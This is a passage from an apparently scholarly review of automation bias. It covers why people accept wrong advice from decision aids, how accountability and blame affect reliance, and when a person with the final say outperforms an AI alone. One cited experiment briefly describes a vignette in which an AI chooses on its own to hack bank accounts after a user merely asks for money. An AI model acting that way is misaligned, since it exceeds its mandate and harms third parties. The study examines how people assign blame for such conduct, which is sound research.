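Only one student in the second experiment clearly knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Three others who accepted the aid's diagnosis said that a nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low. Manzey and his colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The students were questioned after they had accepted the diagnosis, so they may instead have seen the low reading, dismissed it and later remembered the reading that the diagnosis implied. But of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 could not recall everything they had checked.

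Reading times in the first experiment are consistent with this. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, as one would expect if they noticed that something did not fit. Students who missed it spent no longer than usual.

### Attention without a decision

Parasuraman and Manzey gave a general account of such errors in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argued that poor monitoring of automatic systems and uncritical acceptance of a decision aid, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems, both come largely from how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks checks the aid against a gauge and finds nothing wrong. After many such checks, she shifts effort from checking to her other work, and the habit grows stronger because nothing bad happens. She may stop opening the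 gauge, or may open it out of habit while thinking about something else. She does not decide in either case that the aid deserves more weight than the gauge.

The account explains why instructions to check have so little effect, since a person can open every reading as instructed without taking any of them in. It also explains why Skitka's students showed no bias when both sources were on one page. The evidence on where the attention goes is mixed. Skitka's students with the aid followed the moving target no better than those without it, so whatever attention they withdrew from the gauges did not visibly improve their other work. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, however, students with the most automated version of the aid immediately became better at a secondary task, recording carbon dioxide levels at regular intervals.

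Seeing the aid fail made people check more. In the second experiment, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it later gave another wrong diagnosis, 2 of these 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail. The number of correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, 5 or 20, made no significant difference.

Among the students who worked longest, the early failure lowered trust sharply, and their trust ratings then rose slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as trust returned. They opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92 per cent in the group without an early failure. This suggests that trust alone did not determine how much they checked.

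Pilots can also follow an aid against evidence from their own senses. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wing or the tailplane. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than they had without one, mainly because they followed it even though they could feel the aircraft behaving differently. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only named the problem. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, students accepted the wrong diagnosis about as often whether the aid only named the fault or also recommended or carried out the repair.

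### How sure the aid appears

Displaying the probability that an aid's advice is right can also affect how much people check it. Salvador and Sundstrom (1994), in *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, trained people to diagnose faults in a communications network and then asked them to accept or reject an automated diagnosis. Each diagnosis came with a probability that it was right, and people could examine information about the network before answering. When the probability was higher, they accepted the diagnosis more often, including when it was wrong, and examined less information.

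A technician can sensibly accept a diagnosis more readily, and check it less, when the aid shows higher confidence. Suppose a check takes her one minute and always exposes a mistake, and a wrong repair wastes an hour. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 60. When the display shows 99 per cent, she should skip the check, because skipping it saves a minute and loses an average of only 36 seconds. When it shows 90 per cent, she should check.

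This works only if the displayed confidence is accurate. If diagnoses marked 99 per cent are right only 80 per cent of the time, she loses an average of twelve minutes each time she skips a check. The display can lead her to give the advice too much weight, and she is unlikely to notice, because the information she has stopped examining would have shown her that the display is wrong. The stated confidence was accurate in the study by Spain and Bliss, but often not in the one by Cohen and colleagues.

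### Doctors, the public and pilots

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Its suggestions were free of errors for one group, while the researchers deliberately inserted clinically significant mistakes into those for the other. The doctors who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

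About 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the difference between the groups probably understates the errors' effect on doctors who read them. But the trial had no group without advice. A doctor who spotted and ignored every planted mistake would still have lacked the help that the other group received, so some of the difference may come from missing good advice rather than from believing bad advice. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists possible reasons doctors might accept advice uncritically, including time pressure, fatigue, overconfidence in technology and the habit of leaving the thinking to a machine. The trial varied only whether the advice contained errors, so its results cannot show which of these was responsible.

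Jones and colleagues tested students without professional training, and many gave up a correct answer they had been sure of after talking to an assistant that was wrong. But these students had heard the assistant's arguments, so they may have weighed the evidence badly rather than failed to weigh it at all.

Military pilots in one study preferred information from a human to information from an AI when the two were equally reliable. In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) had 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots fly a simulated attack on ground targets and choose between the two sources, each of which was set to be 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Both groups preferred the human, the operational pilots more strongly. The researchers were testing whether older and more experienced people would favour the automated aid more.

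Earlier experiments with two aids gave mixed results. In one that Marchand and colleagues cite, 40 people from an air base (average age 36) chose the automated aid more often as the risk increased. In another, 126 students (average age 19) showed no significant preference.

The pilots' choice does not contradict the findings on omission and commission errors, because the pilots were choosing between two advisers, either of which gave them a finished answer. In Skitka's flying task, participants could either follow the prompt or check a gauge themselves while steering. People probably rely on a machine more readily when rejecting its answer means doing extra work.

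### Acceptance by weighing and acceptance by default

Based on these findings, we can distinguish two ways of accepting advice. In *acceptance by weighing*, the person has her own view, or at least some evidence, notices what the advice implies, and gives it more or less weight. She may do this badly, as the radiologists did when they overlooked that they and the AI had read the same X-ray. In *acceptance by default*, she acts on the advice without comparing it with anything. She may not have looked at the other evidence, or may have looked without taking it in.

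The claim about self-doubt and hidden information can explain acceptance by weighing. A person who knows that her gauge contradicts the alarm needs a reason to follow the alarm, and doubt about the gauge is an obvious one. Manzey's second experiment is consistent with this, since only one student knowingly followed the aid against the evidence. The claim doesn't explain acceptance by default, because a person who accepts advice before forming her own answer has no answer to doubt and doesn't change her mind.

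A defender of the claim can reply that someone who hasn't looked at the gauge is as unsure as anyone can be, and that the alarm is based on a gauge reading she doesn't have. This would save the claim, but any evidence a person ignores would then count as hidden information, even if it were on the panel in front of her, and the claim could no longer predict when she will look.

A better reply is that some people choose not to look. The technician who skips a check at 99 per cent has weighed the effort of checking against the chance of a mistake, taking into account her doubt about whether she could improve on the aid. She accepts the particular diagnosis by default, but she does so under a policy that she has thought about. With such a policy, she should check more when mistakes become more serious, when checking becomes easier or when she learns that the aid is less accurate than she thought.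 Habitual acceptance should change much less in these cases. Skitka's students had been told that the aid could fail, believed that it failed nearly one time in five and could check it at a glance, so a deliberate policy is unlikely to explain most of their errors.

An experiment could separate the two by adding three features to Manzey's life-support task, which already records what people open and what they can report afterwards. First, half of the participants would give their own diagnosis and their confidence in it before seeing the aid's. The other half would not, because Buçinca and colleagues found that committing to an answer makes people rely less on wrong advice, which would change the behaviour under study. Second, the researchers would truthfully tell half of each group that the aid uses only the readings on the screen, and the other half that it has an additional sensor. Third,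 they would measure beforehand how well each participant diagnoses faults alone, to show whose doubts were justified.

If people weigh the advice, those who accept a wrong diagnosis should mostly be people who doubted their own answer or knew about the additional sensor, and they should be able to report the reading that contradicted the aid. If people accept advice by default, few of those who accept the wrong diagnosis should be able to report that reading, and knowing about the sensor should make little difference to those who gave no answer of their own. In that case, asking people for their own diagnosis first should prevent many errors, even among those who say they are sure of it, because it makes them take in the readings.

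About a fifth of Manzey's students who had never seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis. At that rate, the experiment would need about a thousand trained participants to produce fifty such errors in each of its four groups. The researchers could not use fewer participants by giving each person several wrong diagnoses, because one failure is enough to make people check more carefully.

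## Does being held responsible make people weigh advice better?

Skitka's students followed wrong prompts when they could have caught the errors by glancing at a gauge. An employer who wants staff to check the gauge will probably tell them that they are accountable for the result. Whether this helps depends on three things that studies often merge: whether an organisation tells a person she is accountable, whether she feels responsible, and whether other people blame her afterwards. A reactor operator may be told when she starts the job that she is accountable for a valve, feel no responsibility when she obeys the alarm for the thousandth time, and still be blamed when the vessel bursts.

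### Telling people that they will answer for the result

The best evidence that accountability helps comes from an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. In a simulated flying task, students who were told they would be accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. Accountability for steering or for quick responses brought no such improvement. The result for quick responses makes sense, because a student who only has to be quick can simply obey the prompt.

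A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

Making fewer commission errors does not always mean using advice better. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80 times in 100. A person who always follows it makes 20 commission errors. If accountability makes her reject a quarter of its answers at random, she makes only 15, but she gets 65 answers right instead of 80. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, so checking them could only help. The 2000 result is therefore good evidence that accountability makes people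 check, but much weaker evidence about whether they would weigh an alarm well against a gauge that might be wrong.

Professionals responded differently. In a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, instructions meant to make airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often against other instruments and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested accountability as a remedy for that bias in two groups of people, and it too reported a result for those who perceived themselves as accountable.

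Pilots are already legally responsible for their flights, so a researcher's instruction may add little to how accountable they feel, whereas students in a laboratory start with almost nothing at stake. The pilots' result is also only a correlation that the researchers looked for afterwards, and it may arise because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn of it before they form an opinion, and they must expect an audience whose views they don't know and which cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision. When people know what the audience thinks, they tend to agree with it. Aghazadeh,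 Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, similarly worry that managers who report to outsiders may make worse decisions because they anticipate the outsiders' preferences. An operator whose managers believe in the new alarm system may find it easier to defend obeying the alarm than trusting her own reading of the gauge.

Most of this research concerns people who answer to others for decisions made without a machine. Wilkins, in a thesis on the subject, doubts that the findings carry over to work with automation.

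### Taking advice to share the responsibility

Responsibility can also be a reason to take advice. In 1997 Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer proposed that people take advice for three reasons: they are reluctant to refuse help, they want to improve their judgement, and they want to share responsibility for the decision.

A person who wants to share responsibility has little reason to ask how good the advice is. An alarm that only repeats the operator's own gauge gives her no new evidence, but following it protects her from blame as much as following an alarm with its own sensor. In principle this distorts how she weighs advice, though it need not do harm. Yaniv's students gave advice too little weight, so a wish to share the blame might have moved them closer to the best weight by accident.

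Promberger and Baron (2006), in *Do patients trust computers?*, asked people to imagine being patients deciding whether to have an operation. They were more likely to follow a recommendation from a doctor than one from a computer program. They also said they would feel less responsible if they followed a recommendation than if they decided against it, and a doctor's recommendation reduced their feeling of responsibility more than a computer's did. This reduction statistically accounted for part of their preference for the doctor.

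The participants also trusted the doctor more to give a good recommendation, so the study cannot show that a wish for relief from responsibility led them to prefer the doctor's advice. Someone who prefers the doctor's advice for other reasons may then expect to feel less responsible for following it. In a second study, participants wanted more of a say when the advice came from a computer, and also when they had to accept a decision instead of receiving a recommendation.

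If a machine adviser does little to reduce people's responsibility, those who want to share it should prefer human advisers. Aschauer and colleagues found this preference in 2023 among experienced managers who were motivated to share responsibility for their decisions. But in a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues, people advised on an ethical choice felt they shared responsibility as much with an AI adviser as with a human one. Language models may make people feel less responsible than the computer programs people had in mind in 2006 did, but the situations studied also differed.

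People can hand over responsibility to a machine even when they feel no need to protect themselves from blame. Skitka's students who felt less responsible because of the aid also tended to miss more of the events it failed to announce (a correlation of 0.44). Her pairs made as many errors as students working alone, though she had seen reasons to expect either more or fewer. Working with others can make people try harder, but in earlier research by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people alone when watching for brief flashes on a screen. These results are a reason for caution about the European rule that two people must confirm a remote identification. The rule does at least require them to do so separately, whereas Skitka's pairs monitored the same display together.

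### Feeling responsible when there is one option left

An experiment with a simulated delivery drone shows that accuracy and felt responsibility can move in opposite directions. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people each watched ten flights. Each time, the drone ran into a problem such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always among those left.

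People who could select only one action decided faster and more accurately than the others, but their accuracy came from the AI, since they only had to approve the right answer. People with two, four or six options did equally well, perhaps because the AI mostly removed actions they would have rejected anyway.

On the tenth flight every action led to a crash, and the researchers then asked participants how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for it. People with one option felt less responsible than the rest. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. Again, the groups with two, four and six options did not differ. Although people with one option felt less responsible, they did not assign more responsibility to the developer.

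Nobody could have prevented that crash, so the people who felt less responsible had a more accurate view of their influence. But they did not know the crash was unavoidable, and presumably judged their responsibility by how much choice they had. If so, a designer could restore people's sense of responsibility by adding one plausible-looking option, without giving them any more power to prevent harm. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, had warned of the opposite danger, that systems which weaken users' sense of moral agency may erode accountability.

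The experiment varied whether people had a choice and then measured how responsible they felt, so it cannot show whether feeling responsible makes people weigh advice better. People who had a choice felt more responsible and did worse, but they also had a harder task.

### How onlookers judge people who follow or defy advice

People who expect to be blamed have a reason to learn what attracts blame. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) used real money to test whether advice affects punishment. Decision makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a climate charity received 40. Some first read advice, written by another person or by GPT-4, that urged one of the two choices. A separate group of 633 American adults could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision maker, who lost three points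 for each point spent.

On average, the evaluators spent 5.4 points on punishing someone who had kept everything without receiving advice, 4.3 if advice had encouraged this choice and 6.1 if it had urged generosity. So selfish people who followed selfish advice were punished about a fifth less than those who had received no advice. It made no difference whether the advice came from a person or an AI. Evaluators also spent slightly more on punishing generous people who had gone against selfish advice than generous people who had received none (2.2 points against 1.9). They seem to have punished people a little simply for going against advice.

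The advice in this experiment was meant to persuade and gave the decision maker no new evidence. The experiment therefore shows how onlookers treat compliance, but not whether they can recognise a sensible decision to reject mistaken advice.

Onlookers also consider who chose the harmful act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes experiments in which participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts. When the AI was following a user's explicit instructions, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen the method, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. When the roles were reversed, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person carried it out, participants consistently judged the person to be the greater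 cause. A person who follows an AI's instructions should therefore expect less protection from blame than an AI that follows a person's.

A court cannot make an AI pay, so any fault that jurors assign to it has to be reassigned to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents, such as a loss of business data, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36 per cent assigned the AI a share in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

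How often blame moves unfairly depends on the standard used. One juror first gave 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the juror gave the other three 12, 47 and 41. If the company should answer for all of its AI's fault, it should have received 55 per cent, so 8 points leaked to the victim and the user. But the juror may simply have kept the other three shares in proportion. Blame leaked in 71 of 97 cases when judged against the company's full liability, and in 26 of 95 when judged against proportional shares. The user's share grew in 16 of those 26. The more cautious count still suggests that users sometimes absorb blame that jurors first placed on the machine, much as Elish described.

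### Doctors who overrule the machine

Medicine offers the most direct test of whether onlookers punish a professional for rejecting advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave American adults a story about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. The patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the study included German doctors as well as members of the public.

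Both papers mainly compare doctors who accepted the same advice with doctors who rejected it. But when the AI recommends the standard dose, a doctor who rejects the advice has to give an unusual one, so this comparison mixes rejecting the AI's advice with departing from normal practice. Regrouping the ratings by the dose the patient received separates the two.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
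|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The later paper prints 60.07 for the German doctors' third rating, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

For the same dose, every group found the doctor less reasonable if the AI had disagreed. Among Americans, the difference was 1.2 points in 2020 and 0.4 in 2023, for both doses. It may have shrunk because attitudes changed or because the samples differed. In Germany, the difference was statistically clear only for the standard dose among the public and for the unusual dose among doctors. So a doctor who gives normal care against the AI's advice risks a harsher judgement if the patient suffers, though the difference is small in the newer data.

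Radiologists seem to face a larger penalty. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed something on a scan. When the radiologist had missed a brain bleed and no AI was involved, 56 per cent sided with the patient, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). This fell to 50 per cent if an AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly 75 per cent if the AI had found it.

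On these figures, fear of blame pushes a radiologist to report more, whether or not the AI agrees, rather than to conform in every case. If the AI flags a bleed, wrongly overruling it risks a lawsuit, while following a false flag usually causes only an unnecessary further test. By the earlier calculation of when overruling is worthwhile, she should follow almost every flag, so a flag strengthens the push to report. If the AI flags nothing, she risks little by reporting a bleed she suspects. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He added that patients suffer as a result, from anxiety and further tests.

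Two changes reduced the blame. When jurors learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan, the share who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third in the case where the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed. The second change was for the radiologist to read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's flag. In a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, 53 per cent thought she had failed in her duty if she did this and found nothing, compared with nearly 75 per cent if she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it.

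The second change is promising because it rewards the doctor for forming her own opinion first, a habit that makes people less likely to accept advice by default. It also fits Lerner and Tetlock's view that people think more carefully when they must account for how they decided. However, the radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI's verdict also read it twice, so jurors may have rewarded the extra effort more than the order.

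### Following overrides to their consequences

Studies with mock jurors can show what a doctor might fear, but not whether that fear changes how she uses advice. A hospital could test this by recording her first opinion, the AI's output, her final decision and what the patient turned out to have. It could then introduce a new rule about who is held responsible for the decision, starting in different departments at different times, in random order. Regular staff surveys would show whether the rule changed how responsible people felt, and records of complaints and claims would show who actually took the blame.

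Court files alone would give a badly distorted picture of how often doctors are right to overrule an AI. Suppose doctors overrule 10,000 AI flags, 9,900 of them correctly, and ten of the 100 mistakes lead to lawsuits. All ten overrides in the court files are mistakes, although doctors were right 99 times in 100. The stories in the juror experiments have the same bias, since the patient came to harm in each one. Most malpractice cases also settle out of court and don't enter the public record, so researchers would need data from hospitals and insurers.

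The hospital would also have to examine a random sample of the patients whose flags doctors had dismissed. Otherwise it would learn of a missed bleed only if the patient came back, and would count some wrong overrides as right.

If accountability improves judgement, doctors under the new rule should reject more of the AI's wrong advice without rejecting more of its correct advice. If they are mainly avoiding blame, they should accept more of its flags, including false ones, and order more tests. A hospital that counted only missed diagnoses could not distinguish better judgement from blame avoidance, because both would reduce missed bleeds.

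## Does a person with the final say do better than the aid alone?

A hospital with such records could also ask whether its patients would have done better if no doctor had ever overruled the AI. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989, reissued 2013) shows with a few lines of arithmetic that a person and an aid together can easily do no better than one of them alone, although most people expect the pair to beat both.

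### When considering advice makes things worse

Suppose an aid is right 70 per cent of the time and its user, working alone, 60 per cent. She knows the aid makes mistakes, so she considers each recommendation and accepts half of them. This takes time. When she rejects a recommendation she has less time left for the problem, and gets only 40 per cent right. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, her final answers are right

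0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

of the time. That is worse than the aid alone and worse than her own unaided work. She would do better to accept every recommendation, or never to look at one.

One objection is that people accept good advice more often than bad. Lehner and colleagues replied that designers should not count on this, because a user who could tell good advice from bad before working on the problem would be outperforming a better problem solver than herself. Their reply goes too far for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Someone stuck on a crossword clue, for example, can still see that a suggested word doesn't fit the squares. But a moderate ability to sort advice is not enough here. A user who accepts 70 per cent of the good recommendations and 30 per cent of the bad ones is right 66 per cent of the time, which beats working alone but not always following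 the aid.

She can also judge her own ability instead of the advice. Suppose she can instantly predict whether she would solve a given problem, and her predictions are right 70 per cent of the time. If she works on the problems she expects to get right and takes the aid's answer to the rest, she is right 74 per cent of the time. The improvement over 66 per cent comes entirely from the time she saves, since sorting the advice would also give 74 per cent if rejecting it took no time.

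If her mistakes are independent of the aid's, at least one of the two is right 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.4). She could be right that often only if she always knew which one to believe.

### The condition for useful overruling

Let a be the aid's accuracy and o the share of cases in which the person uses her own answer instead of the aid's. In those cases, let g be how often the aid's answer is right and h how often hers is. The pair starts with the aid's accuracy, loses the right answers she discards and gains the right answers she supplies:

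accuracy of the pair = a − o × g + o × h = a + o × (h − g)

So overruling helps only if h is greater than g, that is, if she is right more often than the aid in the cases where she overrules it. The table applies the formula to an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time.

| How she uses the aid | Cases she decides herself | Aid right in those cases | She is right in those cases | Final accuracy |
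|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts half the advice at random | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Accepts 70% of good and 30% of bad advice | 42% | 50% | 40% | 66% |
| The same, but rejecting advice costs no time | 42% | 50% | 60% | 74% |
| The same, but she is never right when the aid is wrong | 42% | 50% | 43% | 67% |
| Asks only when she doubts herself | 54% | 70% | 78% | 74% |

The condition does not depend on her overall accuracy, so a person who is less accurate than the aid can still improve on it. In another of Lehner and colleagues' examples, the aid is right only 55 per cent of the time, but the user accepts 90 per cent of its good advice and 10 per cent of its bad advice. The advice she rejects is right only 12 per cent of the time, so even her 40 per cent accuracy is an improvement, and the pair reaches 68 per cent.

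The fourth row is an aid that solves every problem she can solve, and some more. Lehner and colleagues thought this kind of overlap had a small effect, but they compared its 67 per cent with the wrong row, the second, whose 66 per cent they misremembered as 68. In the second row she is right only 40 per cent of the time after rejecting advice, whereas the overlap example assumes that rejecting advice does not make her less accurate. The third row makes the same assumption, and comparing it with the fourth shows that overlap lowers her score from 74 per cent to 67, turning a gain of four points over the aid into a loss of three. Some loss was inevitable, because a person who is never right when the aid is wrong cannot correct any of its mistakes.

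The better the aid, the more accurately the person must also predict whether she will be right. With an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time, she does better than the aid alone by asking only when in doubt if her predictions are correct more than about 61 per cent of the time. If the aid improves to 90 per cent and she does not improve, they must be correct 86 per cent of the time. When some mistakes do more harm than others, the same condition applies to the average harm from mistakes instead of their number.

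Lehner and colleagues thought designers could help users meet the condition by teaching them how the aid works. They cite a 1987 experiment by Lehner and Zirk in which even a basic understanding of an expert system greatly improved performance.

### Experiments that measured all three

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision. The researchers converted the results to standard deviations to combine scores from different tasks. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

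The average combines two opposite results. The pair did better than people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer, which they must know for the pair to beat both. They describe one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. People identified 55 per cent of hotel reviews correctly as real or fake on their own and 69 per cent with the AI, so by overruling it they did four points worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they got 81 per cent right alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

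Comparing the person and aid together with whichever of them did better alone is slightly unfair to the pair, because the higher scorer in an experiment probably had some luck as well. But that luck can't explain why the results depend so strongly on whether the person or the aid was better.

People may also need time to learn when to overrule. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the review and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants were told the right answers. The typical study was a single session of about 30 questions with no practice. Pairs who got feedback outperformed the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.12, and pairs who got none did worse by 0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when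 the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without.

These comparisons are between studies, and no study assigned feedback at random. But they fit Jones and colleagues' finding that people became warier of a bad adviser only when they learned the correct answers. They also suggest why explanations alone seldom help, since a user who never sees the outcome cannot learn which explanations to believe.

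Most of the AI systems in the 2024 review were older than the language models people use now. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore built a set of AI agents that find and analyse new experiments on generative AI. By 26 October 2026 the agents had covered 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. Removing outlying experiments reduced that loss to 0.20. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

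The evidence for the loss comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, the ones that measured the AI alone. The other experiments can't show whether the person's final say helped. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

### Doctors with language models

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave each of 46 doctors 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer, which cited passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The published counts imply that the model alone was right 87.5 per cent of the time, so the doctors would have done better by always copying its answer.

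In the same counts, doctors who disagreed with the model did not take its advice on 92 occasions when only one of the two was right. The model was right 61 times and the doctor 31 times. By the condition above, these overrides did harm, and they account for most of the gap between the doctors and the model.

The doctors used the citations to judge whether to accept the model's advice. In cases where the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The numbers are small, but they show how a cue that usually helps people sort good advice from bad can mislead them when it seems to support a wrong answer.

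*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its assessment with theirs and comment on both. Other doctors scored the answers without knowing who had written them. Doctors using ordinary reference sources scored 75 per cent. Those who gave their own assessment before seeing the model's scored 82 per cent, and those who saw the model's first scored 85. The model alone scored 90 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 87 according to its results. Neither figure shows that the model did better than the doctors who used it, because the researchers scored only 30 of its answers.

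Evidence on the order of work bears on the earlier advice that people should commit to an answer before they see the aid's. Doctors who saw the model's answer first and doctors who answered first did not differ significantly in overall score, but those who saw the model's answer first did about 9 per cent better on the final diagnosis and the next steps. Committing first protects people from wrong advice, but if the advice is usually right, it may also make them stick to worse answers.

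*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies from research up to June 2025. In the studies that tested both, clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone. Newer models will probably widen the gap on written cases. GPT-5, with the same retrieval system that the skin disease study used, answered 93 per cent of the larger set of questions correctly, which leaves few mistakes for a doctor to catch.

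In both experiments, though, the doctor and the model worked from the same text, so the doctor never had information the model lacked, which is one of the two good reasons to overrule an aid. A doctor at the bedside may notice that the patient is confused, or know from past visits that she doesn't take her tablets. The experiments show what doctors add by reasoning about a shared record, and probably understate what they add in a clinic. The difference may not be large, since the radiologists who also saw the patient's history came only 4 per cent closer to the specialists' verdicts.

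Sometimes the aid has only the information the person gives it. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario and decide what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone from the full scenario, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, and did no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a web search.

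Information was lost at two points. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out symptoms the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but many participants did not include it in their final answer. Using the aid alone is not a real alternative here, because no patient arrives with a complete scenario written by doctors. A model that asked better questions might help more than taking the decision away from the patient.

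### Forecasters with language models

Forecasts made before the outcome is known are a useful test because they can later be checked, and a model cannot have seen the answers in training. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and language models to rank 30 technology projects by how much money they would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, while fundraising was still under way. The rankings by the human evaluators, 346 managers and three trained investors, had correlations with the actual results of between 0.04 and 0.45, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The best model reached 0.74. Pooling forecasts, either within each group or across people and models, did not beat the best model working alone.

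The study set aside how people and models interact, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a person and a model discuss a forecast. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that. People made forecasts with one of two assistants, one designed to give excellent advice and the other to be overconfident and to neglect how often such events usually happen. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, help from an AI improved people's forecasts even when the assistant was overconfident, for reasons the experiment could not isolate. This result shows that an assistant can be worth having, but not that people using one forecast better than the assistant would alone.

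A small pilot suggests that the answer depends on how people work with the model. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had people in Berkeley forecast events that were also bet on in the prediction market Polymarket. She scored errors from 0 (best) to 100, a scale on which always answering "50 per cent" scores 25. People without AI scored 14.7 and the models alone scored 5.5.

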